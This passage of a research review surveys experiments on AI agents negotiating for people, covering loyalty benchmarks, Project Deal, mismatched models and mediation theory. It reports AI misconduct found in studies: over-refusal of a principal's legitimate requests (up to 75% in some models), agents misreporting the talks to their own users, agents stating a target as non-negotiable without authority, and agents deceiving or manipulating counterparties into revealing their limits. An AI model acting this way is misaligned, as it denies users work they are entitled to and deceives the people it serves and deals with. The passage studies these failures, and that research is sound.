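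Warmth may not have caused the extra deals, since entrants chose their own instructions and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. Long conversations may result from a failing negotiation, because parties who can't agree keep talking. The satisfaction scores came from the AI agents themselves, although they correlated moderately with human ratings in a separate check. The agents had no memory of earlier encounters, so none could build a reputation.

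The tournament gives some reason to think that an agent can advocate loyally for its side and still reach deals. MIT Sloan describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it did poorly at claiming value. "Therapist 2.0" also sought the best result for its own side, but its instructions were to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value you can out of this deal". It reached deals, claimed value, created value and left the other side satisfied.

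The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared more thoroughly than most people would. Before each negotiation it worked out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away, and it kept this reasoning from the other side. Some other entries did well by manipulating the opposing model into revealing its private limits. One of these was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction, which lowered its overall ranking. A delegate that falls for such a trick gives its principal's limits to the other side, as house buyers feared their agents would when those agents reported to the seller.

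### Compared with the theoretical optimum

A tournament shows which agents beat which others, but not how close any comes to ideal play. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* measured how close agents come in a game whose equilibrium economists have worked out. A supplier makes goods for 30 each, and a shop resells them for 60. Only the shop knows whether demand will be high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal to each side by a fixed factor that both know. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 is worth 90 if they agree in the second round and 81 in the third.

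In equilibrium, the shop and the supplier agree in 1.25 rounds on average. If the shop moves first, its offer reveals its demand and the supplier accepts. If the supplier moves first, it proposes a contract that a shop with high demand will accept. A shop with low demand rejects it and makes a counteroffer, which the supplier accepts in the second round.

The test covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and the delay reduced their share of the possible surplus to 66%, compared with 96% under equilibrium play. The high agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because both sides knew that goods costing 30 would sell for 60, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem didn't apply.

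The strongest models took longer to settle than the weakest (3.25 rounds versus 2.75) but captured more of the surplus before the cost of delay (98.9% versus 91.0%). The weakest models agreed too early, and in 19.2% of their negotiations they accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties, despite instructions to refuse such contracts. The middle tier did this 0.6% of the time and the top tier never did. A simple program that calculates the profit before the delegate signs would catch this mistake. Settling late may matter less in practice, because a round between two programs takes seconds. The experiment includes a cost of delay to test how the models respond to time pressure, not to estimate what a company would lose.

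The split of the surplus depended partly on which company had made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the shop's share averaged 70% for Alibaba's models, 50% for Google's and 40% for OpenAI's. When top models from different companies bargained with each other, swapping which one was the supplier moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Each side's patience had a much larger effect, accounting for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain.

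A principal can therefore gain by telling its delegate to act more patiently than the principal really is, which is an easy form of strategic delegation. In the experiment, though, each agent was told as fact how patient the other side was. A real rival would have good reason to doubt a claim of patience.

### What counts as disloyalty

A delegate can calculate well and still fail its principal by talking too freely. Developers train AI assistants to help the person they are talking to, but a delegate spends much of its time talking to the other side. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that the habits of a good assistant, such as openness, agreeableness and eagerness for consensus, lead it to disclose information early and concede too much when it bargains for someone. Such an agent may accept a bad deal rather than end the negotiation without one.

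In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) built a test called PrincipalBench around six ways an agent can fail its principal. In their main example, a woman selling a used car asks for $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she wants to keep both her minimum and her eagerness to sell private.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaking a secret | The buyer asks for the seller's minimum, and the agent answers 12,000 |
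| Giving in to pressure | The buyer threatens to leave, and the agent agrees to 11,500 |
| Signalling weakness | The agent remarks that the seller seems motivated |
| Leaking in writing | The agent drafts an advertisement that mentions the minimum |
| Exposing a third party | Someone asks who else saw an incident, and the agent names the witnesses |
| Refusing its own principal | The seller asks for a summary of her own notes, and the agent treats them as secret |

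Li and Shi counted refusing a legitimate request as a failure so that an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything. Nine of the 13 models failed in less than 20% of the trials. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen failed in 54%, 71% and 75%, almost always by refusing legitimate requests and rarely by leaking information.

Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for delegates, including treating the other side as a stranger whose claims prove nothing and never offering the principal's private limit. The rules helped some of the better models but made the overcautious ones worse. Li and Shi then trained small models to follow the rules without being reminded, and these models also improved in one respect but got worse in another. Li and Shi conclude that there is a trade-off between preventing leaks and preventing excessive refusals, and that none of their methods avoided it.

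They see a similar trade-off in Anthropic's account of its own models. Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. It dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. The comparison is loose, because dishonesty and refusing too much are different faults. But the trade-off matters for rivals, who can use what the other side's delegate tells them only if the delegate is honest.

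### The price of revealing a limit

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, takes the definition of loyalty from American agency law, which sets out what a human agent owes a client. The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, covers five duties:

- **Loyalty:** never agree to terms worse than the principal's limit.
- **Obedience:** ask before going beyond the authority that the principal gave.
- **Confidentiality:** keep the principal's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts private.
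- **Candour:** report offers to the principal truthfully.
- **Diligence:** pursue the available remedies when the other side stonewalls.

The scenarios include refunds, medical bills, rents and second-hand sales. An agent succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without breaching any of the first three duties. In one scenario in ten, no acceptable deal exists, so the right outcome is to walk away. A fixed program plays the other side. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and never improves on it.

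Liu measured how much revealing a principal's limit worsens the deal, scoring a deal at that limit as 0 and the best deal a faithful agent could reach as 1. A simple rule-based negotiator that shared useful evidence and kept its secrets scored 0.70 on average. Adding one sentence that stated the principal's limit, with nothing else changed, lowered its score to 0.00. For two language models, the same kind of sentence lowered the score by about 0.3 in cases where they still reached a deal and would otherwise have kept the secret. The drop was smaller because the models bargained less well to begin with. In one case, a phone company offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that she would complain to the regulators if she got less than $145, and she got $145.

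The 17 language models tested succeeded in between 6% and 75% of scenarios, while the rule-based negotiator succeeded in 92%. The models told the other side their principal's limit between 2% and 80% of the time, depending on the model, but agreed to terms beyond that limit much less often. 48% of their agreements involved at least one breach of duty, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that delegates served the people they represented. Liu tested only models whose weights are public, with extended reasoning switched off or reduced, and stronger models may do better. The program that played the other side is also harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit even when they know it.

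The rule-based negotiators show more clearly whether loyalty prevents deals. The careful one reached agreement in 82% of scenarios, while one that never conceded anything did so in only 3%, because the other side nearly always walked away. A negotiator can therefore keep secrets without refusing to concede, but language models may find this hard. When Liu gave one small model the seven rules from PrincipalBench, it breached its duties less often, but its agreement rate fell from 59% to 26%. The careful negotiator's success suggests that the trade-off Li and Shi found comes from how people now train and instruct models, not from loyalty itself, although Liu wrote that negotiator's rules with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked.

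The test also penalizes some useful disclosures. It counts revealing a deadline as a breach of confidentiality, yet the buyer of the boat had to reveal the wish to sail before summer to get early delivery. The opposing program uses a deadline only to press for better terms, never to suggest a trade. Delegates trained to score well on such tests might never discover gains of this kind. None of these tests includes a neutral mediator that could be told about the deadline in confidence.

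Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* measures how much of the available gain an agent wins and how carefully it works. Outcome optimality is 0 if the agent gets the acceptable deal the other side likes best, and 1 if it gets the one its principal likes best. Due diligence is the share of decisions in which the agent acted as a competent advocate would, such as by gathering information before replying and opening with terms that favour the principal. Using both scores separates skill from luck, because an agent that accepts the first offer will sometimes get a good deal.

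Agents acting as buyers closed nearly every sale but scored close to 0, giving the seller almost all the surplus. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of sales. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained with reasonable care in about 90% of sales and still got poor deals. When scheduling meetings, the agents did better but on average still settled for times closer to what the other side wanted. Instructions to work hard for the user raised the scores but did not close the gap.

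Gemini 3 Flash was the seller in every sale, and buyers running on the same model did as badly as the others. The seller's advantage must therefore have come from something other than a better model, perhaps from always making the first offer. Because so much depends on the set-up, the exact scores are weaker evidence about the models than the pattern they share with Liu's results, in which agents reach agreements that serve their principals badly.

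*Loyal Agents* (2026) widens the range of failures that researchers look for. It describes a test with 10,298 samples. Some involve bargaining, and others involve situations such as financial advice and shopping, where an outsider tries to influence what the agent recommends. The test counts damage to the principal's rights and to the quality of the principal's decisions, as well as financial losses.

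### When the user stays involved

In these tests, the agent gets its instructions and then negotiates alone. A real user might check in, answer questions or refuse the final deal, as the principal does in Forethought's design. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games to see what difference this makes. In one version, the agent read its user's preferences in its instructions. In the other, it learned them by asking the user in private, could consult the user during the talks, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. A language model played the user.

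Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They made about five offers instead of three and conceded less each time. The gain was largest in the simplest games, at 36% when the parties haggled over a single price and 26% when they divided 100 dollars. It disappeared in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. The users' involvement seems to have helped agents win a larger share more than it helped them increase the total value of the deal, and in a dispute over a price, a larger share comes at the other side's expense.

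The agents also behaved worse. The share that misled the other side, pressed it with invented urgency or brought in terms not up for negotiation rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. In 14.3% of games, an agent mistreated its own user, usually by misreporting the state of the talks. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would go no lower, which the seller had never said. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of this misconduct earned the agents better deals.

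To find out what caused these changes, Pan and colleagues had some users reply to every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The extra earnings vanished, but agents still mistreated their users in 8.6% of games. When users spoke freely before the talks but stayed silent during them, about half the extra earnings returned, and the rate of mistreatment hardly changed. So what users say improves the deal, but much of the misconduct occurs just because a user is present. The reason is unclear, and real users might have a different effect from simulated ones.

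Agents with a user were also more likely to present a preference as a fixed condition, doing so in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% for agents without a user. In one case, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. The agent made the kind of commitment Schelling described, but without the principal's authority. If agents on both sides did this, they could reach an impasse even though both principals were willing to compromise.

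### People prefer advice to delegation

In an experiment on AI advisers, coaches and delegates, Zhu and colleagues studied how much of the bargaining people hand over when they can choose. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two decided privately whether to accept. If both accepted, the software chose one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, the players' gains determined part of their pay.

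Each group played three games in random order, one with the adviser, one with the coach and one with the delegate. On any turn, a player could use the AI or act alone, and the others could not tell which. Three copies of the AI, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, captured 59.5% of the possible gains when playing together, more than the 53.7% captured by groups of people in an earlier experiment.

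Afterwards, Zhu and colleagues asked the players which kind of help they would want in another game. They also compared each group's joint gain with that of the earlier groups, which had no AI.

| Help available | Players who preferred it | Change in joint gain (share of the maximum) | Joint gain from each accepted trade that AI helped to propose | Joint gain from each accepted trade that a person proposed alone |
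|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points | 3.29 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. Only access to the delegate raised the joint gain by a statistically significant amount, from about 54% of the maximum to about 62%. Even this result is fragile, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but Zhu and colleagues made three, which raises the figure to 10% after correction. The comparison groups also came from an earlier study, not from the same random draw.

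Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. People tend to offer small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which look fair but miss large gains. The AI proposed bigger trades, but only the delegate's offers were certain to reach other players unchanged. Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their offers and altered 29% of its suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of players changed an offer after its criticism, and players stuck to their original choice 96% of the time when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer.

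The filter doesn't explain the whole gap. Players with an adviser completed 158 trades that the AI helped propose, and players with a delegate completed 160 of nearly the same quality. Most of the gap came from trades that people proposed without help, which were worth more in the games with a delegate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' bold offers improved the trades available to everyone, including players who never used one.

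Players who made all their own offers in the delegate games gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier groups without AI, and slightly more than players who used the delegate. On this evidence, the delegates did not enrich their users by exploiting the others. But the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and because people chose whether to use the AI, good bargainers may have been especially likely to play without it. The adviser's offers were just as good as the delegate's, yet players who ignored the adviser gained nothing from its presence, which suggests that such selection explains at least part of the effect. The people bargaining with a delegate also didn't know it was an AI, and might have been more suspicious if they had.

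Many players preferred the adviser because they wanted control. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control". Another, who wanted no AI at all, didn't trust it. The instructions had not told players how well the AI played. The adviser and the coach also left players less time to decide, because the AI took about ten seconds of each one-minute turn to respond and the player then had to read its advice. Zhu and colleagues suggest a delegate that announces each move and goes ahead unless its user objects within a set time.

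The players were strangers who would not deal with each other again. Rivals who expect to negotiate for years may have good reasons to turn down an adviser's cleverest offer in favor of an even swap, which can build trust. Bold offers also do well in the chip game because the possible gains are large and nobody can threaten anyone, and bargaining between rivals often lacks both features.

### Deals that nothing enforces

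A deal is only useful if the parties keep it. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a board game based on Risk. Four players each have a secret goal of conquering two of the map's four regions, and they see only the territory near their own. They can negotiate in private and promise to leave each other alone, share intelligence or send troops, but the rules don't enforce these promises. Forty people from a university played 82 games, with one person against three AI agents in each game. AI agents then played from the same starting positions.

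People kept 65.4% of the agreements they made, compared with 70.2% for a mixed group of AI models. That difference could easily be due to chance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than AI agents, but their figures support this only for Gemini.

Gemini kept its agreements more often than the mixed group of AI agents, but it also tried to deceive the other player more often, in 31% of its negotiations compared with 20%, judging by the reasoning the agents wrote down for themselves. A test that counts only broken promises would therefore miss much of what a principal would want to know about the other side's delegate. The researchers had no such record of people's reasoning, so they could not compare how often people and AI agents tried to deceive.

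People also bargained harder, accepting 56% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 68% for the mixed group and 80% for Gemini. People's deals were simpler and seldom included a promise to send troops to an opponent. The AI agents ended 94% of their negotiations with a deal, significantly more often than people did. People won 41.5% of their games, about the same as Gemini and nearly twice the mixed group's 22.0%.

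O'Neill and colleagues then told AI agents to push for more favourable terms. The agents accepted far fewer offers outright and won 31% of their games instead of 22%. They still closed 95% of their negotiations, so they lost almost no deals by bargaining harder, which is encouraging for people who want AI delegates to represent them loyally. But nobody enforced the deals, so agreeing to one carried little risk, and the opponents were AI agents with the usual tendency to agree readily. The experiment does not show what would happen if every player had these instructions.

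Telling agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate to 33% but lowered the share of agreements they kept from 71% to 62%. A principal who wants only to win a game like this would choose a deceitful delegate. Agents told to deal with a single partner kept 77% of their agreements but won somewhat less often. A lasting relationship seems to make AI agents more reliable, as it does lawyers, but this game gave them little reason to form one.

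In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bargain while moving towards goals on a board. Cooperating meant giving something up early for a later benefit, which created a commitment problem. The agents could negotiate binding contracts, some written as computer code and others in ordinary language that needed interpretation. They cooperated more successfully with these contracts than through ordinary trading.

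## What happens when one side has the stronger AI?

An AI delegate can be loyal and still bargain poorly. If the boat's buyer and seller each send a delegate that serves only them, but the buyer's runs on a better model, the seller may get 65 instead of the 80 they would have got in an even match, though they still gain by selling. Whether unequal AI also leads to missed deals depends on what the weaker side does when it suspects a mismatch.

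### Project Deal

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025, in which its AI model, Claude, did all the trading for 69 employees who volunteered. Each had a budget of 100 dollars, which the company paid afterwards, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, at what prices, and how the Claude delegate trading for them should behave. Their answers became the delegate's instructions. The delegates then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

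Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Only one run was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods afterward. It used only Opus and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 from more than 500 listed items. The employees filled in a survey before learning which run was real and how the runs differed.

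The mixed runs show what the better model was worth to the person who had it.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Price of the same item, when selling | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price of the same item, when buying | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No, narrowly |
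| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher | No |
| Fairness of a deal, from 1 to 7, where 4 is even | 4.05 against 4.06 | No |

The median price was $12, so the better model was worth about a fifth of a typical item's price. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and for $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at spotting good opportunities. The extra money came at the other side's expense. Some of the extra deals may also have come at others' expense, if an Opus delegate reached a buyer before a Haiku delegate could. The market as a whole does not seem to have been harmed. The three runs that weren't real averaged about 199 deals each, slightly more than the real one.

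People with the weaker model hardly noticed. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, and people may have cared less about a few dollars than about which items they ended up with. But they saw the results of all four runs, while in a real market they would have seen only their own deals and had nothing to compare them to.

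Tough instructions didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the advantage was no longer significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that this conflicts with an earlier study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions to their agents did affect the results.

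The participants were volunteers from one company, trading cheap goods with each other. No one tried to trick another person's delegate into revealing its limit, a tactic that would probably have hurt the weaker model more.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had employees in six offices trade books through their agents. Anthropic then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the bargaining more than the instructions did. The markets fell short of the best possible result mainly because the agents knew too little about the employees they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent could predict which of two books its user would prefer with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

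### Other unequal matches

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. The baseline was the price when both sides used DeepSeek-R1, the strong model in this comparison. Sellers with one of three weaker models got 9.5% less on average, and those with the worst of the three got 14% less. Buyers with a weaker model paid about 2% more. The comparison covers only cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so it doesn't show whether unequally matched agents reach fewer deals.

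The weak agents also agreed to deals that their principals would reject. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen agreed to prices above its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, although its buyer wanted to spend $500. These models are now old, and stronger ones make such mistakes less often.

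The gap remains among newer models from the same company. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini 480 times, and every negotiation ended in a deal. As the seller, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 in the same role. GPT-5.2 earned more partly because it held out slightly longer. Together the two models created as much value as two equal models did, so the mismatch affected only how they divided it.

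When models from different companies negotiate, the more capable one doesn't always get the better deal. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to Google's and OpenAI's top models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in agreement.

In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models run a simulated online business for a year and bargain with its suppliers. The best of 18 models, Claude Opus 4.7, kept 81% of the range between the highest and lowest possible prices, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, kept 60%. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the talks it finished with honest suppliers. These experiments all suggest that, at present, a weaker AI mostly costs its principal money and seldom prevents a deal. But current models accept deals very readily, and none of the weaker sides could choose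 not to negotiate.

### The argument that large firms will take the gains

*Game Over*, by the legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller (2024), begins with the hopeful case. AI can work out the other side's interests and alternatives from public information and past behaviour, which makes bluffing harder. It also makes talks cheaper. If both parties see the same bargaining zone, they should quickly agree to split the surplus equally, because that is the obvious choice.

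Eidenmüller expects large companies to have better negotiating AI than their opponents. Anyone can use a free chatbot, but specialised negotiating tools are expensive to build. A large company can spread the cost over thousands of deals, train the tools on its own records and hire experts to run them. It will therefore see the bargaining zone more clearly than its opponent does, and can offer barely more than the opponent's reservation value. Eidenmüller cites game theory work in which the better-informed player captures almost the whole surplus.

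Eidenmüller argues that even full transparency wouldn't produce equal outcomes, because a powerful company can shift the bargaining zone. He compares the weaker party's position to a chess endgame in which the player can only choose how to lose. Suppose the boat's buyer owns most of the boatyards nearby and can make it harder for the seller to find another buyer. If the lowest price the seller will accept falls from 60 to 40, the price that splits the surplus equally falls from 80 to 70, even though both sides have the same AI and hide nothing.

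His main example is Walmart, which in 2022 began using a chatbot from the company Pactum to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts. The chatbot offered a fixed menu of trades, such as later payment in exchange for 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended the contract. It reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers that took part, and Walmart saved an average of 1.5%. The fixed menu fits Eidenmüller's prediction about scripted offers. The small saving and the 36% of suppliers that didn't agree fit less well with the idea that the larger party takes nearly everything.

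Experiments support his point about specialised tools. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller agent trained for bargaining did better than leading general-purpose models. It never sold below its cost, while some of the general-purpose models sold at a loss in up to 38% of trials.

His point about information has less support so far. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gave one side's agent more information than the other's. Contrary to theory, the less informed side got more of the surplus, whether it was the buyer or the seller, in all five models tested. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, offer a possible reason. Their agents correctly worked out what the other side valued but rarely used this to win more of what they valued themselves, and the opening offers largely decided the result. Models can also waste a strong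 position, as in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), where they conceded more when they had good alternatives and less when they had bad ones.

Current general-purpose models therefore fail to use two of the advantages that Eidenmüller's argument depends on. Training could change that, and the companies he worries about are the ones most able to pay for it.

### The argument that cheap AI helps the unrepresented

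Most people have never had a professional negotiate for them, so even a mediocre AI negotiator might be an improvement. *PieArena* (2026) compared AI agents with people at an elite business school on negotiation cases used in teaching, and found that the best agents performed at the level of MBA students. In the Pittsburgh arbitrations, a plaintiff who faced a lawyer gained a lot by hiring one, but the fee took about half of the gain. An equally good AI that cost almost nothing would have let the plaintiff keep nearly all of it.

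*Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that dominant firms could use their data to build better agents, which would attract more users and supply more data. But it also suggests that widely available consumer agents could compare prices, flag deceptive pricing and negotiate for their users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents could reduce it. In the chip-trading game, Zhu and colleagues found tentative evidence that people without AI can even benefit when others use it.

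The two arguments make different comparisons. People with Haiku did worse in Project Deal than people with Opus, but many of them might never have sold their old belongings without an AI. A tenant with a cheap delegate may likewise pay less rent than one who never haggles, but more than one with the best delegate. The tenant loses overall only if the landlord's AI improves the landlord's result by more than the cheap delegate improves the tenant's. To settle this, researchers would have to compare people who face a company's strong AI without an AI of their own with people who face it with a cheap one, which none of these experiments did.

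### When the weaker side should refuse

Suppose the boat's seller could expect to make 70 by meeting the buyer in person, after allowing for the time and trouble. The seller can send a weak AI delegate and have a simple program block any price below 70. However strong the buyer's AI is, the seller either gets at least 70 or meets the buyer in person. If the limit holds and stays secret, the weak delegate can waste some time but can't do much harm.

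This protection can fail if the delegate reveals the limit, because the buyer will then offer 70 both online and in person, and the seller can no longer do better by meeting in person. It can also fail if the limit is hard to set. A boat has one price, but a supply contract also has terms on delivery, liability and termination, and a weak delegate may give up something that its principal never thought to value. The principal may not find out for years. Refusing to negotiate by AI therefore makes most sense when the contract is large and complicated, and least sense for a used lamp, where meeting in person may take more effort than the sale is worth.

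Uncertainty about the other side's AI can also prevent good deals. Suppose a seller who lets its AI negotiate gains 20 when the buyer's AI is no better, but loses 10 when the buyer's AI is much stronger and talks the seller's AI into a bad sale. Meeting in person is worth 8 to the seller. If half of all buyers have the stronger AI and the seller can't tell which, using its own AI is worth 5 on average, so the seller won't use it with anyone. Buyers with ordinary AI then lose a quick deal, and buyers with the stronger AI gain nothing from having it.

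### What could even the match

Disclosure would help in this example. If the seller could check which model each buyer used, they could leave buyers with ordinary AI to the delegate and meet the others in person. Buyers with ordinary AI would have a reason to disclose it voluntarily, and sellers would then suspect anyone who didn't. But the model's name isn't enough, because Qwen3-Max was a weak seller despite being a strong model, and a company can train or instruct its delegate in ways that the name doesn't reveal. A record of how the delegate performed against standard opponents would be more informative.

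*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* discusses credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. This could work in a market with many buyers and sellers, but it would not help a customer with only one phone company to choose from, or two governments that share a border.

Another remedy is to give everyone a good delegate, through a basic public service or Krier's vouchers. Project Deal's all-Opus runs were a small example of equal access, but using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee an equal split. When Alibaba's strongest model in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took 91% of the surplus. A principal who explains their wishes badly will get less from the same model, and equal access doesn't remove the power to move the bargaining zone.

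Suppliers could instead limit how hard their delegates press a weaker opponent. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. A delegate that held back would not be fully loyal to its customer, and customers might prefer a supplier whose delegates pressed harder. But if the other side could see the restraint, it could also benefit the stronger party, because people who would otherwise refuse to negotiate by AI might agree to do so.

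A shared mediator that equally splits the gains the two sides report would make skill at haggling matter less, but a stronger AI could still judge better how far to understate its own side's gains. The weaker side would also need a say in choosing the mediator, because one supplied by the stronger side could favour that side.

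## Can a neutral AI mediator find deals that the parties miss?

A mediator can't impose a deal, but it can choose which of each side's secrets to pass on, propose trades that neither side would risk suggesting, and calm people down. An AI could do all of this cheaply. Because it works for neither side, it might also find deals that two delegates, each loyal to their own side, would miss.

In the used-car auctions, the buyer and seller speak only to an employee of the auction house, who can therefore control what each side hears. In one sale the seller asked for $3,200, but the employee told the buyer the seller wanted $3,600. When the buyer refused to pay more than $3,200, the employee told each of them that the other had accepted their price.

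Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2020), in *Mediation in Bargaining*, compared 120 such employees across 80,285 negotiations. Chance largely decided which employee handled which car, so the differences in their results mostly reflect skill. An employee at the 75th percentile was 23% more likely to close a deal than one at the 25th. Prices did not differ significantly between employees. The better mediators got people to agree sooner instead of keeping them talking longer, and their advantage was bigger when a deal was unlikely to begin with. Every negotiation had a mediator, so the study doesn't show whether having a mediator is better than having none.

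### How keeping secrets can prevent a war

In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Hörner, Morelli and Squintani worked out when a confidential mediator does better than direct talks. In their model, each rival knows only its own strength. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would reduce its value to 70. Each country is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two equally matched countries would get 35 each from a war, while a strong country would take all 70 from a weak one.

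An equal split doesn't always keep the peace, because a strong country that knows nothing about its rival expects (70 + 35)/2 = 52.5 from war and will refuse 50. If the two tell each other how strong they are, a weak country is tempted to bluff, because it can expect only 30 if it admits its weakness to a strong one. Only the danger of war when both claim to be strong deters it. In the best arrangement that keeps both countries honest, two that claim to be strong split equally one time in five and otherwise fight, and the overall chance of peace is 80%.

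Now suppose each country reports its strength in confidence to a mediator, which follows a known rule:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong country five times in eight, and otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

A strong country that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its rival is weak. The chance that the rival is weak is 3/7, so war is worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 on average. That is the same as the proposal offers, so the country has no reason to refuse. A weak country expects 43.75 whether it tells the truth or bluffs, so it has no reason to lie. It loses less by admitting weakness than it would in direct talks, because a strong rival will sometimes settle for half without learning that the country is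 weak. The mediator can therefore discourage bluffing with less war, and the chance of peace rises to 87.5%.

Hörner and colleagues also proved that the power to impose terms would not help the mediator. In this example an arbitrator would give a strong country 62.5 against a weak one, which the strong country would refuse if it could, because it would get 70 by fighting. The mediator gives it the same 62.5 on average by sometimes proposing 70 and sometimes 50, and the country accepts both.

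Confidentiality doesn't help when strong countries are rare and war is not too destructive, because the mediator's best rule then reveals each side's strength anyway, and direct talks do just as well. Hörner and colleagues also point to earlier work which found that a mediator has no advantage over direct talks when each side's secret is its own cost of fighting. That was B's secret in the dispute where A gambled on a high demand, so a mediator of this kind would not have removed A's reason to gamble.

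The mediator must also sometimes quit. When two strong countries report honestly, an equal split would suit both, but the mediator still has to walk away half the time. If it always proposed the split, every weak country would claim to be strong. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, objects that only an automaton would behave like this, since a real mediator wants to prevent the war. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may lose its advantage if the mediator can't commit to quitting. An AI mediator could be the automaton the theory requires. But the people who run it would know that a peaceful deal was available and would be tempted to restart the talks. If the countries expected this, weak ones would claim to be strong.

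### Honesty without more peace

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, had 144 people, mostly students, play this game for money. Half of them played with the numbers above, and the table gives their results. In some rounds the players sent each other messages about their strength. In others they sent the messages to a computer that followed the mediator's rule, which everyone could see on screen, or to another participant who mediated without a fixed rule.

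| Who received the messages | Weak players who admitted weakness | Games that ended in peace |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent | 31% | 57% |
| A participant acting as mediator | 38% | 50% |
| The computer | 57% | 55% |

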